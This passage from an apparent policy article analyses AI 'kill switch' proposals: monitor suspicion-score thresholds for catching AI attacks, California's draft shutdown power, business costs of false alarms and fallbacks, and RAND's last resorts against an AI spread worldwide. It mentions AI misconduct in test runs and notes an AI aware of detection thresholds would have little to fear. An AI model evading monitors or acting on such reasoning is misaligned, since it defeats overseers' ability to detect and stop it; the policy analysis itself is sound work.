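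The evidence standard is harder to judge. In the suspicion-score example, with an attack on one day in 1,000, the score has to reach about 4.5 before an attack is more likely than not, and fewer than one attack in 100 scores that high. If attacks come on one day in 12, close to the rate of misconduct in AISI's test runs, a score of 2.2 is enough and 42 per cent of attacks reach it. A state that insisted on near-certainty about a rare event would almost never act in time. California's standard is looser, because officials would need compelling evidence only of a serious *risk*. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would also apply only when a company refuses to contain its system, so officials would usually have more evidence than one alarm. CalMatters adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within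 48 hours instead of 15 days.

None of this is law yet. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December.

### What a needless shutdown would cost

For businesses that depend on AI, losing access to it is a more immediate worry than the AI's reaction. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Small firms are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 was a small example of such disruption, and other models were available throughout.

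A prepared fallback would reduce the harm from a false alarm. The Kill Switch Act lists measures for the Secretary to consider, including moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's filters already rely on a similar fallback. A hospital that can switch to last year's system loses little from a false alarm, so officials have less reason to hesitate over a real one. A fallback would also make the threat of shutdown more credible to the AI.

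Many organisations are not ready even for a small shutdown. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time. Organisations that can only unplug everything will suffer serious disruption from false alarms, and will probably put off acting on real ones.

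Researchers at RAND have considered last resorts against an AI that has already spread around the world, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. If the alarm were false, the shutdown would needlessly interrupt payments, hospitals and power grids everywhere, and the pulse would do damage that nobody could quickly repair.

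If using such a measure by mistake would be as bad as missing a real attack, officials should act only when an attack is more likely than not. In the example with one attack in 1,000 days, that again means waiting for a score of about 4.5, and they would miss more than 99 per cent of attacks. An AI that understood this would have little to fear from the threat. The pulse is also dangerous because missile-warning officers in other nuclear states would see the launch and the explosion. After a false alarm about an AI, they could see a real missile in flight and have only minutes to work out what it was for.
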